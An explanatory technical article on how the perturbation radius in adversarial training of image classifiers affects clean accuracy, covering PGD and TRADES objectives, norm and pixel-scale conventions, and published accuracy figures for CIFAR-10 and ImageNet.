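# How the size of the perturbation budget drives the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training

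## What adversarial training does and what its radius sets

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, because pixel changes that a person would barely notice can make an ordinary network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. During training, an algorithm alters each image in the most damaging way it can find, up to a fixed limit, and the network learns from the altered image with the original label. That limit is the perturbation radius, or budget, written ε. Whoever trains the model picks ε beforehand. It determines which changes the model learns to resist, and largely determines how much accuracy the model loses on unaltered images.

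Increasing the radius can greatly reduce clean accuracy. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the same training method at two radii on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The trained model classified 81.12% of unaltered test images correctly when no pixel value could change by more than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and 64.93% when the limit was 16 steps.

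### Classifier, loss and adversarial example

A classifier with weights θ takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Each training input has a label y, and a loss function L maps the scores and the label to a number that is small when the right class scores well above the others. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of y. The loss is about 0.1 when the right class has a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it has a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the training set low.

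*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified input but receives a different prediction.

The distance between the original and perturbed images depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the L-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may change every value by up to ε at once. Under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, so a large change to some values leaves less room to change the others. A radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is given, and converting between the two norms depends on the number of pixel values in the image.

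### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the classifier, δ is the change to the input, and 𝒟 is the distribution that the images and labels come from. The inner problem, the attacker's, is to find the permitted change to an image that raises the loss the most, with the weights held fixed. The outer problem, the trainer's, is to find weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data small. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is below about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the right class keeps more than half the probability everywhere within the radius, so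 no permitted change can alter the prediction.

The radius ε appears in the objective only as the limit on the size of δ. When ε = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Increasing ε allows more perturbations without ruling out any that were already allowed, so for fixed weights the worst-case loss either rises or stays the same.

Two features of the formula matter for clean accuracy. First, the label y is the same for every δ, so the objective assumes that no perturbation within the radius changes what the image shows. Second, the formula has no separate term for the loss on the unaltered image. That image is one point in the permitted set (δ = 0), and its loss counts only when it is the highest in that set.

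### One step of PGD training

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that raises the loss while keeping the perturbation within the radius. For the L-infinity norm, one training step on a batch of images works as follows.

1. **Random start.** Draw a random δ within the radius and add it to the image.
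2. **Gradient sign step.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
3. **Projection.** Where a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, cut the change back to ε, and keep the value within the valid range. Then return to the gradient sign step, for a set number of rounds.
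4. **Weight update.** Feed the altered image to the network with its original label, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and move θ a little way downhill.

In symbols, the middle two operations are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

where Π stands for the projection. One run of the attack per image is enough, Mądry and colleagues argue, since the image gets a fresh random start each time it comes round again in training.

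The weight update needs justification because the worst δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact worst point gives a downhill direction for the whole min-max objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst point. Mądry and colleagues relied on it anyway and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

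For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 (pixel values now on a scale of 0 to 1), the usual attack takes ten steps of 2/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) both use it. At this radius, each pixel value can vary within a range 16/255 wide, and ten steps cover 20/255, enough to cross the range from any starting point. Doubling the radius to 16/255 widens the range to 32/255, which the same ten steps can't cross. Someone who doubles the radius without changing the step size may therefore train a model against a weaker attack than the stated radius suggests.

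In the L2 version, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks all of δ when its length exceeds ε. The 2025 paper pairs an L2 radius of 128/255 with steps of 32/255. Each step requires an extra gradient computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the compute of an ordinary one. The added compute depends on the number of steps, so a smaller radius doesn't reduce it if the number of steps stays the same.

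### TRADES and its weight β

In plain PGD training the radius is the only setting in the objective that trades clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a second one with a method they called TRADES. Its loss gives the unaltered image a term of its own and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. In the form now common, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, also gives, the objective is

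$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

with f_θ here standing for the predicted probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The label appears only in the first term. The second term compares the model's prediction on the altered image with its own prediction on the original, right or wrong, and the attack inside it looks for the δ that drives those two predictions furthest apart. Since the divergence is zero and flat at the original image, a gradient step from there would go nowhere, so Zhang and colleagues begin the attack from a point with a little random noise added.

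The TRADES loss is based on splitting a model's robust error, the share of inputs that it misclassifies somewhere within the radius ε, into two parts. The first is the clean error, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong even when they are unaltered. The second, which Zhang and colleagues call the boundary error, is the share that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another. Robust error is exactly the sum of the two, and the two terms of TRADES are practical substitutes for them.

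The radius ε sets how close to the boundary an input can be before it is penalized, and the weight β sets how much importance training gives to moving inputs out of that zone relative to reducing clean error. When β is zero, the penalty disappears and only ordinary training is left, whatever the radius. When β is very large, the easiest way to keep the penalty low is to give nearly the same prediction for every input. Between those extremes, Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 while holding the radius at 0.031 (just under 8/255). Clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

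Two TRADES models trained at 8/255 can lose quite different amounts of clean accuracy if they use different values of β, so comparing radii is informative only when β is held fixed. The original TRADES paper writes this weight as 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, β is usually 6, though Bartoldson and colleagues use 5, and *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports TRADES at 3, 6 and 9 for a single radius.

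### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and clean error is the share it misclassifies. The clean-accuracy *cost* of adversarial training is the drop in clean accuracy relative to a comparison model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) points out that papers on robust models seldom report such a model, and measures the drop from an ordinarily trained one, preferably of the same architecture. If the architectures differ, the drop also includes the effect of using a weaker or stronger network.

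Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers instead report the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because an attack, especially a weak one, can miss damaging changes that exist.

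PGD can be such an attack. Croce and Hein trace its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy: a network whose scores are very large assigns the right class a probability so near 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and the attack stalls although the decision boundary may be close by. They built AutoAttack to avoid this, and it has become the standard test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each one only on the inputs that survived the ones before:

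- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which does not change when the network scales its scores up;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

The test radius can differ from the training radius. For example, Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, train at 8/255 and test with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Reports of robust accuracy should state the norm, the attack and the test radius, and anyone choosing a model will also want to know the training radius.

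The margin of an input is its distance to the classifier's decision boundary. The overall margin is the shortest distance in any direction, so the margin along a given direction, such as one an attack has found, is never shorter. If the model classifies an input correctly and the overall margin is greater than ε, no change within the radius can alter the prediction. Exact robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test inputs that meet both conditions, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy is the share classified correctly with an overall margin of ε or less. "Margin" can also mean the score of the right class minus the highest other score, as it does in the work of Ye and colleagues. This logit margin is positive exactly when the prediction is right, but it is in units of score, so it isn't directly comparable with ε.

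### The customary radii

Most published results use one of a few settings: an L-infinity radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues adopted these radii from earlier work for RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models, on the understanding that perturbations this small should not change an image's true label. Bunzel still analyses the leaderboard's models at those radii.

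These radii are conventions that have changed over time. By 2019, 16/255 had become the norm for ImageNet, and *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) argued that changes of that size visibly alter the picture. The radii are also not measured limits of perception. When Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the participants spotted most of the altered ones at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

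## Stating a radius: norm, pixel scale and image resolution

Two radii can be compared directly only if they use the same norm, pixel scale and image size, and published radii often differ in all three. For example, the two customary radii for CIFAR-10 are L2 0.5 and L-infinity 8/255. The L2 radius is about sixteen times larger as a number, but it allows less than a third as much change per pixel value when averaged over the whole image.

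### Pixel scale

An image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a grey level. Most training code divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. Many programs then standardise the values by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.2, a change of 8 grey levels becomes 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.157 after standardisation.

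Authors don't always say which scale they mean. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) writes ε = 8 for colours from 0 to 255, and Bunzel uses 8/255 in the text and ε = 8 in the figure captions for the same models. This inconsistency is mostly harmless, because a radius of 8 makes no sense on a scale that ends at 1. Confusing standardised units with the 0-to-1 scale is more dangerous, because the wrong radius still looks plausible. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give their training radii in standardised units, with σ about 0.2, and tell readers to multiply by 0.2 to convert to the 0-to-1 scale. Someone who applies 8/255 directly to inputs standardised this way trains against changes of only 1.6 grey levels. The model will probably keep more clean accuracy than a true 8/255 model, simply because its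 radius is five times smaller. The opposite mistake, applying 0.157 (8/255 in standardised units) to inputs from 0 to 1, allows changes of 40 grey levels.

Standardisation often uses a separate standard deviation for each colour channel. An L-infinity radius then has a different standardised value in each channel, and an L2 radius has no single standardised equivalent. Running the attack on pixel values from 0 to 1, with standardisation as the first layer of the network, avoids the problem.

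### Radii below one grey level

If two 8-bit images differ, at least one pixel value differs by one grey level or more, which is at least 1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. So if an L-infinity radius is below 1/255, the only 8-bit image inside it is the original, and a radius of 2.5/255 admits the same 8-bit images as 2/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this limit to argue that a sensible classifier should keep the same predicted class when every pixel value changes by less than the storage format can record.

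Attacks usually work with real numbers, though, so the effect of saving on a tiny change depends on the rounding rule. *DMS* (2024), a paper on attacks that survive being saved to a file, lists three rules: round up, truncate, or round to the nearest whole number. Rounding to the nearest erases any change under half a grey level and enlarges a change between a half and one to a full level. Truncation erases upward changes of less than one level but turns even the smallest downward change into a full level, and rounding up does the reverse. Saving an image can therefore remove the attack or push the image outside the stated radius.

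Rounding pixel values to whole numbers matters mainly for small perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely affects an attack that changes pixel values by a tenth of their range, but that its own attacks made changes small enough for rounding to matter. It therefore counts only attacks that still work after rounding as successful. When rounding weakens an attack, its method can search nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) analysed 35 attack methods and found that almost all produce real-valued images, some of which become harmless when converted to whole numbers. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding is especially likely to undo attacks that stop just across the decision boundary, because it can push the image back to the correct side.

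A training radius below 1/255 still has an effect, because training uses real-valued inputs and penalises a loss that rises steeply around each image. But an attacker can make changes this small only by supplying numbers directly to the network, without going through an 8-bit file.

### Converting between L-infinity and L2

Let d be the number of pixel values in an image. A colour image has three per pixel, so a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 and a 224-by-224 ImageNet image has d = 150,528. If no value changes by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², and there are d of them:

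$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2}\;=\;\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The two sides are equal when every value moves by the full ε. A single gradient sign step of size ε from the original image does this, except where a value reaches the end of its range. PGD may move some values by less than ε, so the L2 size of its perturbation can be lower.

Conversely, a perturbation of L2 size r has a root-mean-square change of r/√d per pixel value. This is also the radius of the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the L2 ball of radius r. The table gives both conversions, on the 0-to-1 scale unless a value is written over 255.

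| Dataset and stated radius | Largest L2 size | Largest root-mean-square change | Largest change to one value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, L2 3 | 3 | 2.0/255 | 1 (the full range) |

An L2 radius of 3 on ImageNet is six times as large as a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but if spread evenly it allows a slightly smaller change to each pixel value, because the ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

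The root-mean-square figure does not show how unevenly an L2 attacker can distribute the changes. On CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, or 254 values to change by 8 grey levels each. L-infinity 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to change, each by at most 8 grey levels. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other. Bunzel calls L2 0.5 the weaker threat, which fits the averages in the table, but a model trained at L-infinity 8/255 is not guaranteed to resist L2 0.5 attacks.

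Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proposed the √d conversion in general form, with an L2 radius equal to the L-infinity radius times √d, partly because it keeps the ratio between the size of the image and the size of the perturbation constant. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several L2 and L-infinity methods and plotted gradient size, vulnerability and clean accuracy against the converted radius. The L2 and L-infinity curves nearly coincided. However, they tested only with small attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels.

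Converting a radius from one norm to another gives the size of the permitted changes, but it can't predict robust accuracy under the new norm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained two versions of a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, on ImageNet at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. One version cuts the image into patches in its first layer, and the other processes it with two small convolutions. The patch version had 72.40% clean accuracy and 48.60% robust accuracy at the training radius, and the convolutional version had 72.72% and 49.46%. Under an L2 attack of radius 2, which was not used in training, robust accuracy was 38.02% for the patch version and 48.42% for the convolutional version.

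### Enlarging an image

Enlarging an image and its perturbation by repeating each pixel k times in both directions multiplies the perturbation's L2 norm by k and leaves its L-infinity norm unchanged. The L2 norm grows because each change now occurs k² times, multiplying the sum of squares by k². For example, enlarging a CIFAR-10 image sevenfold in each direction, to 224 by 224 pixels, turns an L2 norm of 0.5 into 3.5, while the root-mean-square change stays at 2.3/255.

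However, the attacker can alter the k² copies of each original value independently instead of repeating the old perturbation. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied whether this extra freedom makes robustness harder to achieve in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They used pixel repetition to enlarge MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits, and found that ordinarily trained classifiers became far easier to fool as the images grew.

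They also proved that the enlargement itself did not cause the vulnerability. If every classifier for the small images is vulnerable at L2 radius ε on at least a given share of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged images is vulnerable at kε on at least the same share, and the converse also holds. A large-image classifier can gain this factor of k by averaging each k-by-k block and then applying a small-image classifier, because averaging shrinks the L2 size of any perturbation by at least a factor of k. The best achievable robustness therefore grows in exact proportion to k, but ordinary training fails to achieve it.

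Adversarial training came close to that prediction. The 56-by-56 classifier withstood about twice the L2 radius that the 28-by-28 one did, and the radius doubled again at 112 by 112.

Shafahi and colleagues have a second theorem that seems to point the other way. Take a classifier that assigns class c to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

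$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U_c is the highest value of the class's probability density. It equals 1 when the images in the class spread evenly over all possible pixel values, and grows as they concentrate. At a fixed root-mean-square change, ε grows with √d, so the fraction shrinks rapidly and adversarial examples look unavoidable in large images. But U_c grows too, because neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, and for enlarged MNIST the two effects cancel exactly.

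The content of images can affect robustness more than the number of values in them. MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool with or without adversarial training. So a radius that is easy to defend on one dataset may be hard to defend on another, even when norm, scale and dimension all match.

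Repeated pixels add no detail, which limits how far the MNIST result applies to real high-resolution photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call that experiment inconclusive because it is so simple. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, keeping the subject matter the same. Across a range of architectures, including some built or trained for robustness, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose. They also found that real image classes become more concentrated at higher resolution, which undermines the assumption behind most theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

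### Input dimension to first order

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues look for the cause in the networks. For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times the loss's derivative with respect to it. An L-infinity attacker does best by moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so that all the terms add up:

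$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big]\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If a typical derivative has size g, an L∞ attacker with radius ε can raise the loss by about εdg. An L2 attacker can raise it by about the radius times the L2 length of the gradient. With the converted radius of ε√d and a gradient length of g√d, this is also εdg, so to first order the two attacks raise the loss by the same amount.

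Standard initialisation draws a network's starting weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. This makes g shrink as 1/√d, so the rise in the loss grows as ε√d. At the same L-infinity radius, going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels would multiply that rise by seven. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had made a similar argument for linear models, but it left out the shrinking weights and so predicted growth in proportion to d.

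The proof covers networks with random starting weights and without the shortcut (residual) connections common in modern architectures. The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, vulnerability did grow with √d. PGD training weakened this dependence and, at a large enough training radius, removed it. Clean accuracy at a given L-infinity training radius was the same at all four sizes, including the original, so enlarging the images did not by itself increase the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

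The same study also tested images with real detail, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes. PGD training reached a better trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability on the original 256-by-256 images than on downsampled copies, so more pixels can help a robust model when they carry information.

The attacks in these resolution experiments changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range. That is a fifth of a grey level, which rounding to the nearest whole number would erase, and about 39 times smaller than 8/255. A linear approximation of the loss should work well at that size. At 8/255, the loss can curve considerably within the radius, so the √d law gives reason to expect trouble at high resolution but can't be used to calculate how much.

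### Changing the resolution at test time

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and software resizes them before classification, so the tester chooses the resolution. Singh and colleagues took models trained only on 224-by-224 images at L-infinity 4/255 and tested them at other resolutions. The table shows their results for a large ConvNeXt model, as the percentage of images it classified correctly under AutoAttack at each test radius.

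| Test radius | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Higher resolution helps the classifier, but it also gives an L-infinity attacker more values to change. At small radii the classifier gains more, but at 8/255 robust accuracy is lower at 288 pixels than at 224. Resolution alone changed clean accuracy by 1.8 points between 224 and 288 pixels, enough to confound a comparison between two training radii if the tests used different image sizes.

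No choice of L2 radius gives a neutral comparison between image resolutions. Keeping the radius at 2 while adding pixels lowers the permitted average change, which weakens the attacker. Singh and colleagues instead raised the radius in proportion to the side of the image, to about 2.57 at 288 pixels. This keeps the root-mean-square change constant but lets the attacker alter any single value by more. With the radius scaled this way, higher resolution improved L2 robustness only marginally.

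### Adding pixels that carry no image

A radius also depends on which values the attacker may change. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. Their main model expands each side by a factor of 5, to 160 by 160 pixels, so 96% of the values are constants. With ordinary training, clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. Some of that rise may reflect a weak baseline, since Bunzel lists 93.02% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the same type of network.

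The attacks could change any pixel in the expanded images, including the inserted ones, within an L-infinity radius of 8/255. This is nominally the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but on the expanded images it permits an L2 size of up to 8.7 instead of 1.74. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on normal images. These figures can't show the exchange of robustness for accuracy that Bai and colleagues describe, because the network trained on normal images had almost no robustness to lose.

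When Bai and colleagues reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy went back up to 86.25%, because most of the attack had gone into pixels that hold no part of the picture. With an expansion factor of 2 instead of 5, accuracy after the reset stayed at 0.00%. The attacker did not plan for the reset, and one who did would use the whole budget on the original pixels, so the 86.25% is not a robust accuracy at 8/255 in the usual sense. The paper presents the reset as a diagnostic tool, not a secure defence. None of the models were adversarially trained, so the experiment also does not show how the radius affects clean accuracy in adversarial training.

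### What to report with a radius

A reader can convert a radius, and check someone else's conversion, if the report gives:

- the norm, and the scale of the pixel values, with the σ of each channel if the radius applies to standardised inputs;
- the height, width and number of channels of the image at the point where the attacker changes it, and whether resizing or cropping comes before or after;
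- the values the attacker may change, since some studies restrict them, as *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) does by confining perturbations to a smaller subspace of the 150,528-dimensional input;
- whether the altered image stays within the valid pixel range, and whether the test rounds it to whole grey levels.

For an L2 radius, the root-mean-square change is also useful. A complete entry might read: "L-infinity, ε = 4/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, applied to all values of a 224 × 224 × 3 image after resizing and cropping and before standardisation, clipped to the valid range, without rounding." Training and testing need separate entries if their settings differ.

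## Measuring clean accuracy at each radius

To measure how the radius affects clean accuracy, researchers train the same network by the same method at several radii and test every model on the same unaltered images. *SORA* includes this comparison for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity radii of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Clean accuracy falls by about two percentage points for each 1/255 added to the radius.

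### The curve on CIFAR-10

The sweep compares several fast methods, which attack each training image with a single gradient step instead of ten. The simplest is FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes a step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value before taking the same step, and it gives the most regular results in the sweep.

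| Training radius | N-FGSM clean accuracy (%) | Points lost per 1/255 since the row above | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.94 | | |
| 4/255 | 87.40 | 1.4 | 66.44 |
| 8/255 | 79.05 | 2.1 | 48.73 |
| 12/255 | 69.36 | 2.4 | 37.54 |
| 16/255 | 61.20 | 2.0 | 29.23 |

Clean accuracy falls by an average of 1.4 points per 1/255 between 0 and 4/255, then almost linearly by an average of 2.2 points per 1/255 up to 16/255. The sweep has no measurements between 0 and 4/255, so we can't tell where the decline starts to steepen. The figures in the last column make sense only if each model was tested against an attack at its own training radius. That would mean the 4/255 model faced a much weaker attack than the 16/255 model, so the figures don't show that it is more robust.

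The paper doesn't name the network used in the sweep, but the N-FGSM result at 8/255 is identical to the one it reports for PreActResNet-18, a small 18-layer residual network. The zero-radius row above also comes from the PreActResNet-18 results. Training probably lasted 30 epochs (passes through the training set), the length the paper gives for its timing runs with this network and dataset. Clean accuracy at each of the four radii is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation below 0.6 points.

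N-FGSM also doesn't clip the total change to ε, so a single pixel value can move by up to 3ε during training, and the root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε. Much of that change is random noise, which does far less damage than a deliberate change of the same size. Multi-step training, which keeps the change within ε, gives similar results. In the same paper, ten-step PGD training at 8/255 reaches 79.37% clean accuracy, against 79.05% for N-FGSM. The PGD models of Addepalli and colleagues also lose 2.0 points of clean accuracy for each 1/255 increase in radius between 8/255 and 16/255.

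Clean accuracy does not always fall by two points per 1/255, though. The next table shows how much the same PreActResNet-18 loses under ten-step PGD training on four datasets in *SORA*. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. PathMNIST contains colour images of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST contains grey images of kidney cells, for which *SORA* uses a smaller radius to avoid changing what the images show.

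| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary training (%) | PGD training (%) | Points lost per 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.94 | 79.37 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 73.89 | 53.57 | 2.5 |
| PathMNIST | 8/255 | 88.20 | 77.62 | 1.3 |
| TissueMNIST | 3/255 | 70.54 | 57.75 | 4.3 |

The TissueMNIST model loses almost as much clean accuracy at 3/255 as the CIFAR-10 model does at 8/255. The loss also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PreActResNet-18 loses 13.6 points, while the larger WideResNet-28-10 loses 10.7, dropping from 93.99% to 83.34%.

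### L2 radii and ImageNet

For L2 radii, a useful source is MadryLab's *robustness*, a 2019 software library that comes with a set of trained models. Its developers tested each model at several radii, so the results show both the robustness gained and the clean accuracy lost by training at a given radius. The figures below are for ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack. All values are percentages of test images classified correctly.

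| L2 test radius | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 95.25 | 92.77 | 90.83 | 81.62 |
| 0.25 | 7.34 | 81.19 | 82.31 | 75.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 62.13 | 70.11 | 68.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 20.66 | 40.22 | 52.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 4.97 | 18.05 |

The curve bends more clearly here. Clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points as the radius grows from 0 to 0.25, and by another 1.9 from 0.25 to 0.5. From 0.5 to 1.0 it falls by 9.2 points, more than twice the total drop from 0 to 0.5.

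Raising the training radius from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points but improves robust accuracy at every test radius in the table, including 0.25. Raising it again to 1.0 improves robust accuracy only at test radii of 1.0 and above. Someone who expects attacks no larger than 0.5 would get lower clean and robust accuracy from the 1.0 model than from the 0.5 model.

The same network trained at L-infinity 8/255 has 87.03% clean accuracy, 8.2 points below ordinary training. That is about one point per 1/255 of radius, half the slope in the N-FGSM sweep. MadryLab did no special tuning for adversarial training, so the difference probably comes from the larger network and the training schedule. For a different network, the shape of the N-FGSM curve is a better guide than its exact slope.

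ImageNet is more expensive. MadryLab's ImageNet models, also ResNet-50, give these percentages:

| L-infinity test radius | Ordinary training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 76.13 | 62.42 | 47.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.03 | 33.38 | 33.03 |
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 12.73 | 19.52 |
| 16/255 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 4.82 |

Clean accuracy falls by 3.4 points per 1/255 of training budget up to 4/255, and by 3.6 points per 1/255 from there to 8/255. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 14.5 points. It improves accuracy against attacks of 8/255 by 6.8 points but does not improve it against attacks of 4/255.

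At an L2 radius of 3, MadryLab's ImageNet model has 57.90% clean accuracy, a loss of 18.2 points. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several other architectures at the same radius in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* For the three that they also report with ordinary training, clean accuracy fell from 73.66% to 56.78%, from 65.26% to 50.05%, and from 60.97% to 41.03%. The network that was least accurate to begin with lost the most, about a third of its accuracy under ordinary training.

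These results also show the limits of converting between norms. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.0 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 4.6/255 but lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 8.2 points for an L-infinity radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 3 corresponds to 2.0/255 and lowers clean accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 13.7 for an L-infinity radius of 4/255. In both cases, the L2 radius reduces accuracy more despite allowing less change on average, probably because an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on the pixels that matter most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that converted L2 and L-infinity curves nearly coincide, but that agreement evidently doesn't extend to these models.

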